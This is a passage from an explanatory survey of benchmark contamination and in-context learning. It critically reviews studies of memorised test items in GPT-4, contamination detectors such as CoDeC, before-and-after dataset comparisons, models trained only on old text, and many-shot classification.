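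## Examples that bring out memorised benchmark text

The lists in the previous section recovered facts, which a model can learn from many texts, but a model can also memorise a single text word for word. This is a problem for benchmarks, the public sets of test items that researchers use to compare models. If the training text contained the items, which researchers call contamination, the model may answer them correctly from memory. In their 2024 paper, revised in April 2025, Golchin and colleagues asked whether examples in a prompt make a model recall more of these items.

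### The completion test

They used four datasets that GPT-4 had probably seen in training:

- WNLI has pairs of sentences. The second repeats part of the first with a name in place of a pronoun, and the label states whether it follows from the first.
- RTE also asks whether one sentence follows from another, with sentences from news articles and Wikipedia.
- TREC sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person.
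- DBpedia sorts short descriptions from Wikipedia into 14 classes, such as animals.

The researchers took 200 items from each dataset and split each one in two. The first piece was usually a random 60% to 80% of the item, but in WNLI it was the first sentence. GPT-4 had to write the second piece. Its prompt included 0, 25, 50, 100 or 200 other items from the same dataset, also split in two.

The prompts came in three versions. The first named the dataset, gave each item's label and asked GPT-4 to finish the item exactly as it appeared in the dataset. The second kept the labels but left out the dataset's name, which makes it the closest to an ordinary few-shot prompt. The third had only the pairs of pieces.

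GPT-4 classified each completion as an exact match, a near-exact match or neither, and people then checked its verdicts and changed 5% of them. The standard for a near-exact match was generous. The judging prompt's example paired the original "Microsoft's Hotmail has raised its storage capacity to 250MB" with the completion "Microsoft has increased the storage capacity of its Hotmail e-mail service to 250MB", which a model could write without having memorised the original.

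With the middle version of the prompt, GPT-4 matched 11% to 16.5% of the items without examples, depending on the dataset. With 25 or 50 examples it matched 18% to 63.5%, and with 100 or 200 it matched 24% to 75%. The researchers also measured how well GPT-4 labelled the items at each number of examples, and correlated that accuracy with the match rate:

| Dataset | Matches with 200 examples | Accuracy compared with no examples | Correlation, all matches | Correlation, exact matches only |
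|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 75% | Higher | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DBpedia | about 53% | Higher | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| TREC | about 40% | Higher | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| RTE | 24% | Lower | −0.30 | −0.50 |

On TREC and DBpedia, the match rate jumped between 0 and 25 examples and then stayed level. The experiment included no counts in between, so the jump may have come with the first example or two, as it does on many other shot curves.

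Naming the dataset raised the match rate only when the prompt had no examples. With 25 or more examples, the fullest prompt did no better than the middle one. Removing the labels also made little difference, except on WNLI. Golchin and colleagues concluded that the text of the examples is mainly responsible for bringing out memorised items. They linked this to Min and colleagues' finding that random labels barely hurt accuracy.

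### Guessing the ending

The text of the examples would also matter much more than their labels if GPT-4 were learning what the items look like and guessing the rest. One WNLI item begins "Steve follows Fred's example in everything. He influences him hugely." After 25 examples GPT-4 continued with "Fred influences Steve hugely", and after 50 it wrote the original, "Fred influences him hugely".

Anyone who had read 25 WNLI items could probably do the same. The second sentence repeats the last clause of the first with a name in it, there are only two possible names, and the label shows whether to use the right or wrong one. GPT-4 still has to work out who influences whom, which is what WNLI tests. The match rate and accuracy therefore partly measure the same skill on this dataset, and they could rise together even if GPT-4 had never seen an item.

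The exception for labels fits this reading too. WNLI contains pairs of items with the same first sentence and different second sentences, one true and one false. Without a label, the prompt doesn't indicate which second sentence the researchers want. GPT-4's match rate with 200 examples dropped by 22.5 points when Golchin and colleagues removed the labels, and they found that the number of such items accounted for the whole drop.

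TREC questions are about ten words long, so the missing piece is usually two to four words. For "Who released the Internet worm in the", GPT-4 wrote "1980s ?" after 25 examples and the original "late 1980s ?" after 100. Memorisation is a good explanation, because the date can't have come from the other questions, but a model that knows the famous worm dates from 1988 could also produce the same words.

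In DBpedia, the item "Coleophora gobincola is a moth of" ends with "the Coleophoridae family", which can almost be guessed from the moth's name. Given 25 examples, GPT-4 completed the item but added that the moth lives in Spain. Given 50, it matched the ending exactly. Golchin and colleagues treat such changes from near-exact to exact as memory becoming more explicit, but here GPT-4 may simply have learned how long the items are.

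The researchers defend counting near-exact matches mainly by pointing out that the curves have the same shape when only exact matches count. That answers the worry about generous scoring, but an exact match can also be a guess. A stronger check would be to run the same prompts on items that GPT-4 can't have seen, but neither the main text nor the appendices include this. The researchers picked the four datasets because earlier detection methods, which Golchin and Surdeanu had developed themselves, indicated that GPT-4 had trained on them. One of those methods also asks a model to complete items.

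The experiment also covers only one model, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't keep to the format when prompts were long, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety filters blocked it from reproducing the items. Each call with 200 examples cost about a dollar, and the researchers write that cost would have limited them to one model anyway.

### False alarms on unseen text

Since then, other researchers have measured how often models complete text that they can't have memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) starts with a deliberately silly case. A chat model asked to repeat a famous line will reproduce it perfectly, but it will do the same with a sentence you have just made up, so the repetition is no evidence that it had memorised the line. The evidence for memorisation is the difference between how often a model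 completes text from its training data and how often it completes similar text from outside it.

They applied this to OLMo 2 32B, a base model with public training data. They collected 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that predate the end of its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, which came later. The model saw 50 tokens of a passage and had to produce the next 10 or the next 50 exactly:

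| Length of the ending | Matches, training text | False alarms, later text | False alarms as a share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

For short endings, about a quarter of the suspected cases of memorisation were false alarms. The few apparent false alarms on long endings came from a single passage, which turned out to be in the training data.

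The researchers also give a rule for judging a single text. Suppose N comparable texts are known to be outside the training data, and the model gives each a score for how readily it produces the text. Then for the suspect text s,

p(s) = (1 + number of outside texts that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

If 4 of 999 outside texts score at least as high as the suspect text, p is 5/1000, or 0.5%. A small p means that a text the model had never seen would rarely score so high. The rule works for any prompt, including one with many examples, as long as the researchers use the same prompt for the outside texts. If the examples teach a model to guess endings, the outside texts score higher too, so the suspect text needs a higher score to get the same p.

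Applying the comparison to WNLI would require new sentence pairs that follow the same pattern. If GPT-4 completed half of those after seeing 200 examples, memory would account for only about 25 of its 75 percentage points.

Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, examined the completion test itself on mathematics problems. Anand gave seven open models the first part of each problem, with no examples, and flagged the problem as memorised when the model's ending overlapped heavily with the real one. For Qwen2.5-7B's chat version, with problems cut at 60%, the test flagged 31.5% of those with at most 8 words left but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 words left. Most TREC endings are shorter than 8 words.

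The rate of exact matches also depended on how much of the problem a model was given. On 60 competition problems from 2025 and 2026, no model reproduced an ending exactly when given 40% or 60% of the problem. When given 80%, the models together reproduced 8.6% of the endings. Three of the models might have seen the 2025 problems in training, but the rate was still 6.2% on the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models. Many of these problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which is all that remains to be completed after 80% of the problem.

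Golchin and colleagues cut their items at between 60% and 80%, so some of their matches are probably false alarms. Anand's result is more favourable to them, because exact matches gave no false alarms at 60%. But the competition problems are longer than TREC questions, and neither Anand nor Cooper and colleagues put examples in the prompt, so it is unknown how quickly false alarms would increase as examples are added.

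Anand also expected stock phrases shared by many problems to explain at least 30% of the flags, but they explained 21%. Most of the guessable endings depended on the particular problem, for example when its last words restated a quantity it had already defined. A good control therefore needs more than text in the same style, so Anand gave the same problems to models from other families. Qwen2.5-7B was flagged on 22.6% of all problems, but only half of those flags (11.4% of all problems) were on problems that the other families generally couldn't complete.

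The test can also miss contamination. Two of the seven models were DeepSeek models made by training Qwen2.5-Math further. In earlier work by Mingqi Wu and colleagues, one Qwen2.5-Math model had reproduced 54.6% of the problems exactly, but both DeepSeek models showed almost no recall beyond what the other model families showed. They may still benefit from having seen the problems without being able to recite them, though Anand treats this only as a possibility.

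### Five points per correlation

Golchin and colleagues' second main claim is that memory helps explain why examples raise accuracy. The correlations in the table look strong, but each seems to rest on only five pairs of numbers, one for each number of examples. With five pairs, two unrelated quantities have a correlation of at least 0.88, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. DBpedia's correlation is 0.88, and TREC's is lower when only exact matches count.

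The shape of the curves makes matters worse. Here is an invented dataset on which both quantities rise once and then wobble:

| Examples | Match rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 70 |
| 25 | 40 | 80 |
| 50 | 41 | 79 |
| 100 | 40 | 81 |
| 200 | 41 | 80 |

The correlation is 0.98, but it drops to −0.71 without the first row. It is high only because both numbers were lower without examples, as almost anything that examples improve would be, including the share of answers in the right format.

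Golchin and colleagues attribute all of the improvement in accuracy on WNLI to memorisation, because the match rate accounts for nearly all of the variation in accuracy. But match rate and accuracy could rise together without one causing the other. The researchers also propose that examples help once the match rate reaches about 40%, a threshold based on three datasets above it and one below.

Comparing items at the same number of examples gives better evidence because it avoids the problem with the curves. GPT-4 labelled the items it could complete more accurately than the items it couldn't in nearly all settings, even without examples. The comparison is still imperfect because some items may be easier both to complete and to label, as the WNLI example suggests.

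The RTE result doesn't fit well with the theory that remembering an item's text also means remembering its label. The match rate rose there too, although less, while accuracy fell below its zero-shot level. Golchin and colleagues conclude that memory helps only when the model has memorised a lot. Another possibility is that remembering an item's text doesn't necessarily help GPT-4 with the label, and that the examples raised accuracy on the other three datasets for the usual reasons, unrelated to memory.

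*Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) addresses the same question with a broader definition, which also counts a task as memorised if the model's training text contained similar word patterns. By that definition, a model that completes a WNLI item from knowledge of similar sentences is using memory. This avoids the dispute over guessing, but it no longer distinguishes a model trained on the test from one trained on a lot of English.

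In *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, Capano and Böhler use a cleaner design for models that work on tables. They fine-tune a model on known rows, so they know what it has seen. They then give it multiple-choice prompts whose examples carry no information about the answer, so it has to rely on what its weights contain.

### Longer prompts draw out more text

Before anyone studied how examples bring out memorised text, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that the amount of memorised text a model produces depends on the length of the prompt. They used models whose training text was public, gave a model the beginning of a passage from that text, and counted the passage as extractable if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

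GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, reproduced the endings of 33% of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450. The sample deliberately included many passages that appear repeatedly in the training text, so the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves. On a random sample, GPT-J reproduced about 7% of endings after a prompt of 950 tokens.

Carlini and colleagues also ran a control, which the GPT-4 experiment lacks, by giving the same prompts to GPT-2 models trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, while a model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%.

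Later work mostly agrees that longer prompts bring out more memorised text. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the Pythia models, with up to 12 billion weights, reproduced more sentences when they were given more context and fewer when they had to produce a longer ending. *Shared Path* (2025) tested multilingual models on prompts of 35, 85 and 135 tokens and found more memorisation with longer prompts, apart from a few exceptions.

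Even a helpful prompt reveals only part of what a model has stored. Cooper and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, based on how much more probability the model assigns to its passages than to those of a newer book by the same author. With 50-token prompts, 100,000 attempts at each passage would reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word.

Golchin and colleagues present their result as an extension of Carlini's, in which other items from a dataset also count as context. But in Carlini's experiment, the added tokens are the ones that preceded the ending in training, so each one makes the passage easier to identify. Other TREC questions in random order can only help identify the dataset. Twenty-five of them are surely enough for that, which could be why the match rate on TREC stopped rising after that.

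### A detector that relies on the opposite effect

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict all this. An example from the same dataset usually makes a model more confident about text that wasn't in its training data and less confident about text that was.

The method, called CoDeC, generates no text. For each item in a dataset, the researchers:

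1. feed the item to the model and record the average log-probability of its tokens, which measures how well the model predicted them;
2. put another item from the same dataset in front and measure the first item's tokens again, skipping the first ten to avoid the jump between texts;
3. subtract the first figure from the second.

The dataset's score is the share of items for which the difference is negative:

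score = (number of items whose confidence fell) / (number of items)

In one illustration, Pythia 1.4B predicted nearly every token of an abstract about trapping cold atoms less confidently when another abstract on a similar subject came before it. Both abstracts were in its training text. For a school mathematics problem that was not in its training text, adding an unrelated problem from the same set beforehand made most tokens easier to predict.

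The researchers tested 13 models with known training data. If we pick a dataset that a model trained on and one that it didn't, the first has the higher score 99.9% of the time. With a simpler method, based only on how well the model predicts the text, this happens 75.7% of the time. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, though some reached 60%. The researchers treat any score above 80% as a warning. When they fine-tuned models on a new dataset, its score rose above 90%.

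Zawalski and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. An example gives the model information about a dataset's style, vocabulary and format. A model that trained on the dataset already has that information, so it gains little, and the extra text interferes with its memorised sequences. *ReCaLL*, a 2024 method, had already used a version of the second effect by putting unseen text in front of the suspect passage. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) also found that unseen text in front lowers the probability of training passages more than that of other passages.

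A high CoDeC score doesn't prove that a particular text was in the training data, since training on paraphrases raises the score too. A low score can also be misleading. A dataset that repeats one text scores 0% whether or not the model has seen it, because the example is identical to the text being tested.

In one real case, Alibaba deliberately trained its Qwen2.5 models on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test set. The smallest chat model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 100% on the training questions and 27% on the test questions, as expected. But the base models with 7, 14 and 72 billion weights scored only 68%, 70% and 45% on the same training questions, so none would have set off the warning. Zawalski and colleagues think that larger models rely less on memory. A low score for a large model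 is therefore weak evidence that the model never saw a benchmark.

### Whether both results can hold

Both findings can be true because CoDeC records any fall in confidence, however small, while a completion changes only if a different token becomes the most likely one. Suppose a model gives each token of a memorised ten-token ending a probability of 0.95, and putting an example in front lowers this to 0.90. The probability of the whole ending falls from 0.60 to 0.35, and CoDeC counts the item as seen. A model that always writes its most likely token still produces the same ending, so the completion test counts a match with or without the example.

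This explains why matches might survive a loss of confidence, but not why GPT-4's matches increased. The most likely reason is that its zero-shot prompt was unclear. GPT-4 is a chat model, and half a question with no examples doesn't show whether it should finish the question, answer it or comment on it. CoDeC avoids this problem because it feeds the model the real text and measures the probabilities the model assigns to it. When the prompt named the dataset and asked for the exact ending, GPT-4's zero-shot match rate rose, so the first 25 examples must have helped partly by making the task clear.

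The two interpretations are still in tension. If Zawalski and colleagues are right, a dataset that becomes more predictable after a few examples is probably one the model had not memorised. The rising match rates on WNLI, DBpedia and TREC would then look more like GPT-4 learning the style of the items than recalling memorised text.

However, CoDeC can't settle this for GPT-4. It needs the probability of every token in a given text, and it can fail on chat models. GPT-OSS-20B scored above 99% on every dataset because it tended to end the text or switch to a conversation. Its confidence dropped even when the preceding text was identical to the item.

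Researchers could run both tests on a model with public training text, such as OLMo 2, using items from that text and comparable items written later. If examples raised the match rate equally for both sets of items, the model would be learning the dataset's style from them. If the rate rose only for the training items, the examples would be bringing out memorised text. If the model's confidence in those items also fell, both groups of researchers would be right.

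## Tasks that did not exist when the training text was written

A developer can delete every copy of a benchmark from the training text and still leave thousands of similar problems, with answers, for the model to learn from. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, therefore distinguish test items from other examples of the same task. Suppose a test contains a film review labelled negative. If the training text has the same review with the same label, they call it test data contamination, which the completion experiments on GPT-4 looked for. If the training text has only other reviews with star ratings, they call it task contamination.

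A zero-shot prompt for a contaminated task contains no demonstrations, but the model may have seen many in training. Li and Flanigan call a model zero-shot only if it has seen no examples of the task anywhere, so many published zero-shot scores would not meet their definition.

The usual methods for removing benchmark text from pretraining data leave other examples of the same tasks in place. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a procedure that OpenAI also used for GPT-3. A program finds runs of 8 to 13 words that also occur in a benchmark and deletes them, along with up to 200 characters on each side. If the benchmark tests whether a model can predict a review's star rating, a different review with its own rating stays in the data because it shares no such run with the test. The paper mainly finds that models improve when their pretraining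 text resembles the tasks they face later, so the remaining examples can noticeably improve performance.

### Datasets from before and after

Li and Flanigan first looked for contamination by comparing dates, since a dataset published in 2023 can't be in text collected in 2021. They tested 12 models: five versions of GPT-3, from the original to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and seven open models with about 7 billion weights each. Of their 16 classification datasets, nine dated from 2009 to 2019 and seven from 2021 to 2023. In 136 of the 192 pairs of a model and a dataset, the dataset came out before the model's developers collected their data, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards.

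For each pairing, the researchers asked whether the model beat the majority baseline, which is the score of a program that gives every item the most common label. It is a low bar, since the program doesn't read the items. Their published scores give these counts:

| Prompt | Older datasets: pairings above the baseline | Newer datasets: pairings above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 67 of 136 (49%) | 7 of 56 (13%) |
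| A few demonstrations | 91 of 136 (67%) | 12 of 56 (21%) |

Demonstrations improved performance on both the older and newer datasets, but they didn't close the gap. If the models could learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples, the gap should have at least narrowed.

Li and Flanigan then removed five of the 56 pairings because the model could write examples of the task when asked, which they took as a sign that its training data contained some. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of the remaining 51 pairings. In that pairing, an early version of GPT-3 classified the sentiment of news sentences, scoring 50.4% without demonstrations and 52.9% with them, against a baseline of 39.7%.

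### Hard datasets and weak models

Li and Flanigan checked whether the newer datasets were harder. They left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, such as GSM8K's school mathematics, and fine-tuned a model on each of the remaining datasets. The model's accuracy had almost no relation to the year the dataset came out (R² = 0.001).

But fine-tuning gives a model a whole training set of examples, so the check can't show whether a task is easy to convey in a short prompt. Two of the newer datasets, CREPE (2023), which tests whether a model can recognize that a question rests on a false assumption, and one about statements in legal wills, account for 20 of the 56 newer pairings. A model beat the baseline in only one of those 20, even with demonstrations. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat the baseline on all nine of the oldest datasets when it had demonstrations, but it scored 36.5% on the wills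 dataset, against a baseline of 55.7%. Four open models had training data recent enough to include the wills dataset, and only one beat the baseline, by about a point, so the low scores seem to come more from the dataset's difficulty than from models not having seen it.

The models in the newer pairings were also weak. Half of these 56 pairings come from the four models with the oldest training data, which supply only about a quarter of the older pairings. This can't be the whole explanation, because Li and Flanigan also compared old and new datasets within each model and still found a significant difference.

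Some zero-shot failures had more to do with the form of the answer than with the task. The original GPT-3 labelled 0.3% of film reviews correctly with no demonstrations and 91.7% with them. Guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so the model can't have been giving valid labels without demonstrations.

The most serious problem is that a new dataset may test an old task. The news sentences date from 2021, but people had been labelling text by sentiment for many years. By Li and Flanigan's own definition, almost any model trained on web text has seen examples of this task. Date comparisons can show that a model does better on datasets it may have been trained on, but not how it would do on a task it wasn't trained on.

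A late release date also doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen a dataset. One of the newer datasets labels statements about US interest rates as "hawkish" or "dovish". Its creators tested it on GPT-3 before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI trained on those queries. Three of the later GPT-3 versions could write examples of the task.

### Exact matches on Spider

Li and Flanigan also used Spider, a set of questions that a model has to turn into SQL, the language for querying databases. They first left the names of the tables and columns out of the prompt and counted how often a model produced exactly the original query. Then they put the names back and measured how often its queries returned the right result. Across the models, the two numbers had a correlation of 0.88. (A caption in the paper gives 0.88 as the square of the correlation, which would make the correlation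 itself 0.94.)

Li and Flanigan read this as strong evidence that contamination raised the scores. But a question about how many singers there are suggests a table called "singer", so a model that writes good SQL will match some queries by guessing. Better models would then have more matches and higher accuracy even if none had seen Spider. They accept they can't say how much of the improvement contamination caused.

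Inspecting training data gives more direct evidence, and the researchers could inspect the small datasets used to fine-tune two of the open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, from LLaMA. In the five cases where they found more than one example of a task, the fine-tuned model beat LLaMA by 7 to 15 points. However, Alpaca's largest gain, 24 points, was on CREPE, for which they found no examples.

### The same comparison on newer models

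*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) repeated the before-and-after comparison on eight newer models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. It used mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025, a period that includes every model's training cutoff. o4-mini wrote 1,643 multi-step reasoning questions based on theorems in the papers. On average, the models scored 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs.

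The researchers also blanked out terms in the papers' abstracts and asked three of the models to fill them in. Here the scores fell slightly after the cutoff:

| Model | Physics questions, before cutoff | After | Blanks in abstracts, before cutoff | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 40.5 | 49.7 | 49.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.6 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 37.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.3 | 16.8 | 34.2 | 32.7 |

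Three other models, tested on blanks from an earlier collection of mathematics papers, lost 3.5 to 5.3 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a drop after the cutoff depends on how researchers write the questions. A model may have memorised the original wording that remains in an abstract with blanks, whereas a new question about a theorem hides its source. When the team had a model rewrite LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems on which earlier researchers had found a clear drop, the drop disappeared. One weakness is that o4-mini, one of the models tested, also wrote the questions and marked the answers.

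Smaller studies of newer models mostly agree. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) found no significant difference between puzzles from before and after December 2024. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent decline on recent exams. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) had AI agents try to rediscover published research findings. A GPT-5 agent scored 61.8 on easy findings from before its cutoff and 61.6 on later ones. The corresponding scores were 38.6 and 31.7 on medium findings, and 18.2 and 22.5 on hard ones. With only 40 tasks and wide error margins, a difference of ten points either way could go undetected.

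So Li and Flanigan's most negative result, that models barely beat a program that ignores the question, probably reflects the limits of models from 2020 to 2023 more than those of language models in general. These later tests have the same limit as theirs, though, because a physics question written in 2025 is new but the training text already contains countless physics questions. To give a model a task with no precedent, researchers have to remove the precedents from its whole training text.

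### Teaching Python to a model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained only on English text from before 1931. The 260 billion tokens of training text include books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. None of these should mention a digital computer, so programming is about as new to the model as a task can be.

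The researchers gave talkie and smaller models of the same kind problems from HumanEval, a test in which a model reads a description of a Python function and writes the code. The prompts contained randomly chosen Python functions as demonstrations. Each model had 100 tries at each problem, and the problem counted as solved if at least one try was correct. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then

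P(solved) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its tries would get credit for it 63% of the time, and one that solves it in 0.1% of its tries would get credit about 10% of the time. The measure can therefore detect very weak ability, but a high score wouldn't mean that the model could program reliably.

For comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a twin of each model, with the same architecture, on modern web text, which includes code. The old-text models did far worse than their twins but improved slowly and steadily with scale. All their correct answers were one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to a function in the prompt.

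The most interesting answer was a decoding function for a cipher that moves every letter five places along the alphabet. The prompt contained the encoding function, and the model copied it and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, and people were writing about such ciphers long before 1931. But with 100 tries, a model that copies the nearest function and changes a character or two could also get it right by luck.

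Even so, talkie must have got its Python from the prompt. Its training text could have taught it arithmetic, ciphers and how to follow a pattern, but not what a line beginning with "return" is for. This is stronger evidence that a model can use something new from its examples than GPT-3's word puzzles, which might have been in GPT-3's training text. However, talkie made only very limited use of the new material.

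The twins differ in text quality as well as code. Old documents have to be scanned, and the software that turns scans into text makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the raw output of ordinary scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. On tests of knowledge, about half the gap between talkie and its twin remained after removing questions that would make no sense in 1930. Some of the difference in programming could therefore come from noisy text rather than the absence of code.

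### Later text that slips in

Keeping modern text out is also difficult. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion weights, could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues suggest that such leaks may come from misdated documents and from old books with modern introductions or footnotes.

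Leaked text about later history is much less of a problem for the Python test than leaked code would be. Wrongly dated documents could include some code, but a model that had read much of it could probably write programs longer than one line.

Levine and colleagues hoped to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026 and estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), published that September, still lists the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind, so it is unclear whether the slow improvement in Python would continue or speed up in a much larger model.

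Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a similar model, TypewriterLM, with an earlier cutoff and stricter filters. It has 7.24 billion weights and learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They compared base models on general tests and didn't include programming. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Text up to | Weights | School science (ARC-Easy) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) |
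|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 36.1 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 65.9 |

Talkie needed more than eight times as many weights as GPT-2 XL to reach a similar score on HellaSwag. But HellaSwag consists of modern prose, which Talkie and TypewriterLM have never read. Luo and colleagues took the items about fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite some of them in the style of the 1800s. On the rewritten items, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, and Talkie scored 52.3%, almost level with Qwen3-4B.

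The modern technical English in HumanEval's function descriptions could also have held talkie back. A model trained on text up to 1930 has to learn from the demonstrations what a "string" is in programming, as well as how to write a function. HumanEval is therefore a fair test of learning something wholly new, but not of how well the model would learn a new task described in language it knows.

Luo and colleagues tested for leaks by asking the models about 1,744 historical events. The instruction-tuned version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and correct details for 0.1% of the events after its cutoff, and the instruction-tuned version of talkie did so for none. When the year wasn't required, the rates were 0.6% for TypewriterLM and 0.9% for talkie. These low rates are limited evidence against leaks, because the test can find a leak only if the model can recall what it has read. Talkie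 gave the right year and details for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM for 6.2%.

Luo and colleagues traced one leak to the dates of long-running journals. Library records gave the year a series began, so the filter let through later volumes of series that started before 1913. TypewriterLM learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from these later volumes.

### Tasks made of random tokens

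Even without controlling the training text, researchers can also make a task new by building it from random tokens. The model can't have memorized the prompt, because no document has contained that sequence. *Illusion or Algorithm?* used several such tasks, mostly on the Pythia models.

In the simplest task, the prompt has ten random tokens, then a target token, then ten more random tokens, then the first ten again. The model should continue with the target. Pythia models with 410 million or more weights did this 98.6% to 99.9% of the time, while the one with 70 million did it 4.8% of the time. The larger models can therefore do the task without having seen the particular text before. This counts against a strong reading of Golchin and colleagues' results, in which examples work mainly by helping the model recall memorised items.

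Still, ordinary documents repeat names, phrases and whole passages all the time. A model that learns to predict them has good reason to learn to copy, so the tokens are new here but the operation isn't. A less familiar operation gave much worse results. Each demonstration had four random words followed by one of them, always from the same position, and the model had to work out which position to copy. These are the percentages of correct answers:

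| Position to copy | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.8 | 87.8 |
| Second | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Third | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Fourth | 90.1 | 99.1 |

Pythia did no better on the rule for the second position than the 25% expected from choosing one of the four words at random, though a person would see that rule as easily as the rule for the fourth. GPT-3 had similar trouble with reversed words.

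Even simple copying depended on the training text. The rarer the tokens in a pattern, the less accurately the models copied it, with a correlation of about −0.7 or stronger in the larger models. The paper uses a token's number in the model's vocabulary as a rough measure of how common it is, because the software that builds the vocabulary usually adds common tokens first. A program that simply copied whatever came next would be equally accurate on common and rare tokens. The paper concludes that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor a general algorithm, and that it stays tied to the statistics of the pretraining text.

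It also argues that more scale won't remove this dependence, because the gap between common and rare tokens shrank early in training and then stayed roughly constant in models of every size. But the largest Pythia model has only 12 billion weights, so the claim is a guess for frontier models.

Arithmetic, a more ordinary task, shows a similar dependence. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often numbers occur in GPT-J's public training text and tested the model with up to 16 demonstrations. With two demonstrations, it got 35.9% of multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the rarest tenth. With 16 demonstrations, the gap was still 73.3 points. Part of the gap may exist because some common numbers, such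 as 10 and 20, are also easy to multiply.

In a harder version, the researchers replaced the word "plus" with the symbol "#", so the model had to infer the operation from the demonstrations. Going from two to 16 demonstrations raised its accuracy from 7.8% to 26.2%, but the accuracy gap between numbers that were common in the training data and numbers that were rare grew from 18.1 to 38.5 percentage points. Improvement from additional demonstrations can therefore depend heavily on pretraining, even when the prompt contains a symbol with a new meaning.

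*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models can use such a meaning after picking it up. The prompts defined new relations between words and then set simple tasks that relied on them. Open models often failed these tasks even when their internal states had captured the relations. The strongest reasoning models available in early 2026 couldn't use the new patterns reliably either, though newer ones may do better.

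## Classification with hundreds of examples

GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so Brown and colleagues could rarely fit more than a hundred examples into a prompt. Other models of the period had the same limit, and *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual maximum at about 32 examples. The limit stayed low because a standard language model compares each token with every token before it, so doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples the computation.

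Li and colleagues got around this with a design that compresses distant parts of the prompt. They trained two small models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, that could process up to 256,000 tokens, and gave them up to 2,000 examples. Across ten datasets, the best scores came at an average of about 12,000 tokens, so adding examples stopped helping far below the models' token limit.

By 2024, GPT-4o accepted 128,000 tokens and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to a million. Developers could also save computation by putting the same examples before every question, processing them once and reusing the result. So most studies with hundreds of examples use the same randomly chosen set for every question.

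### From ten examples to two thousand

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested models with about 7 billion weights on datasets for sorting short texts into categories. The table compares two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The original has room for 100 to 162 examples from these datasets. The second, which other researchers had adapted to read 80,000 tokens, received up to 2,000 examples. Each score is the best accuracy at any number of examples, averaged over ten random draws of examples.

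| Dataset | Labels | Original version | Long version | Examples the long version needed for 95% of its best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 82.3 | 90.0 | 75 |
| TREC-fine (same questions, finer types) | 50 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 500 |
| NLU (requests to a voice assistant) | 68 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 500 |
| Banking-77 (bank customers' queries) | 77 | 56.4 | 88.1 | 750 |
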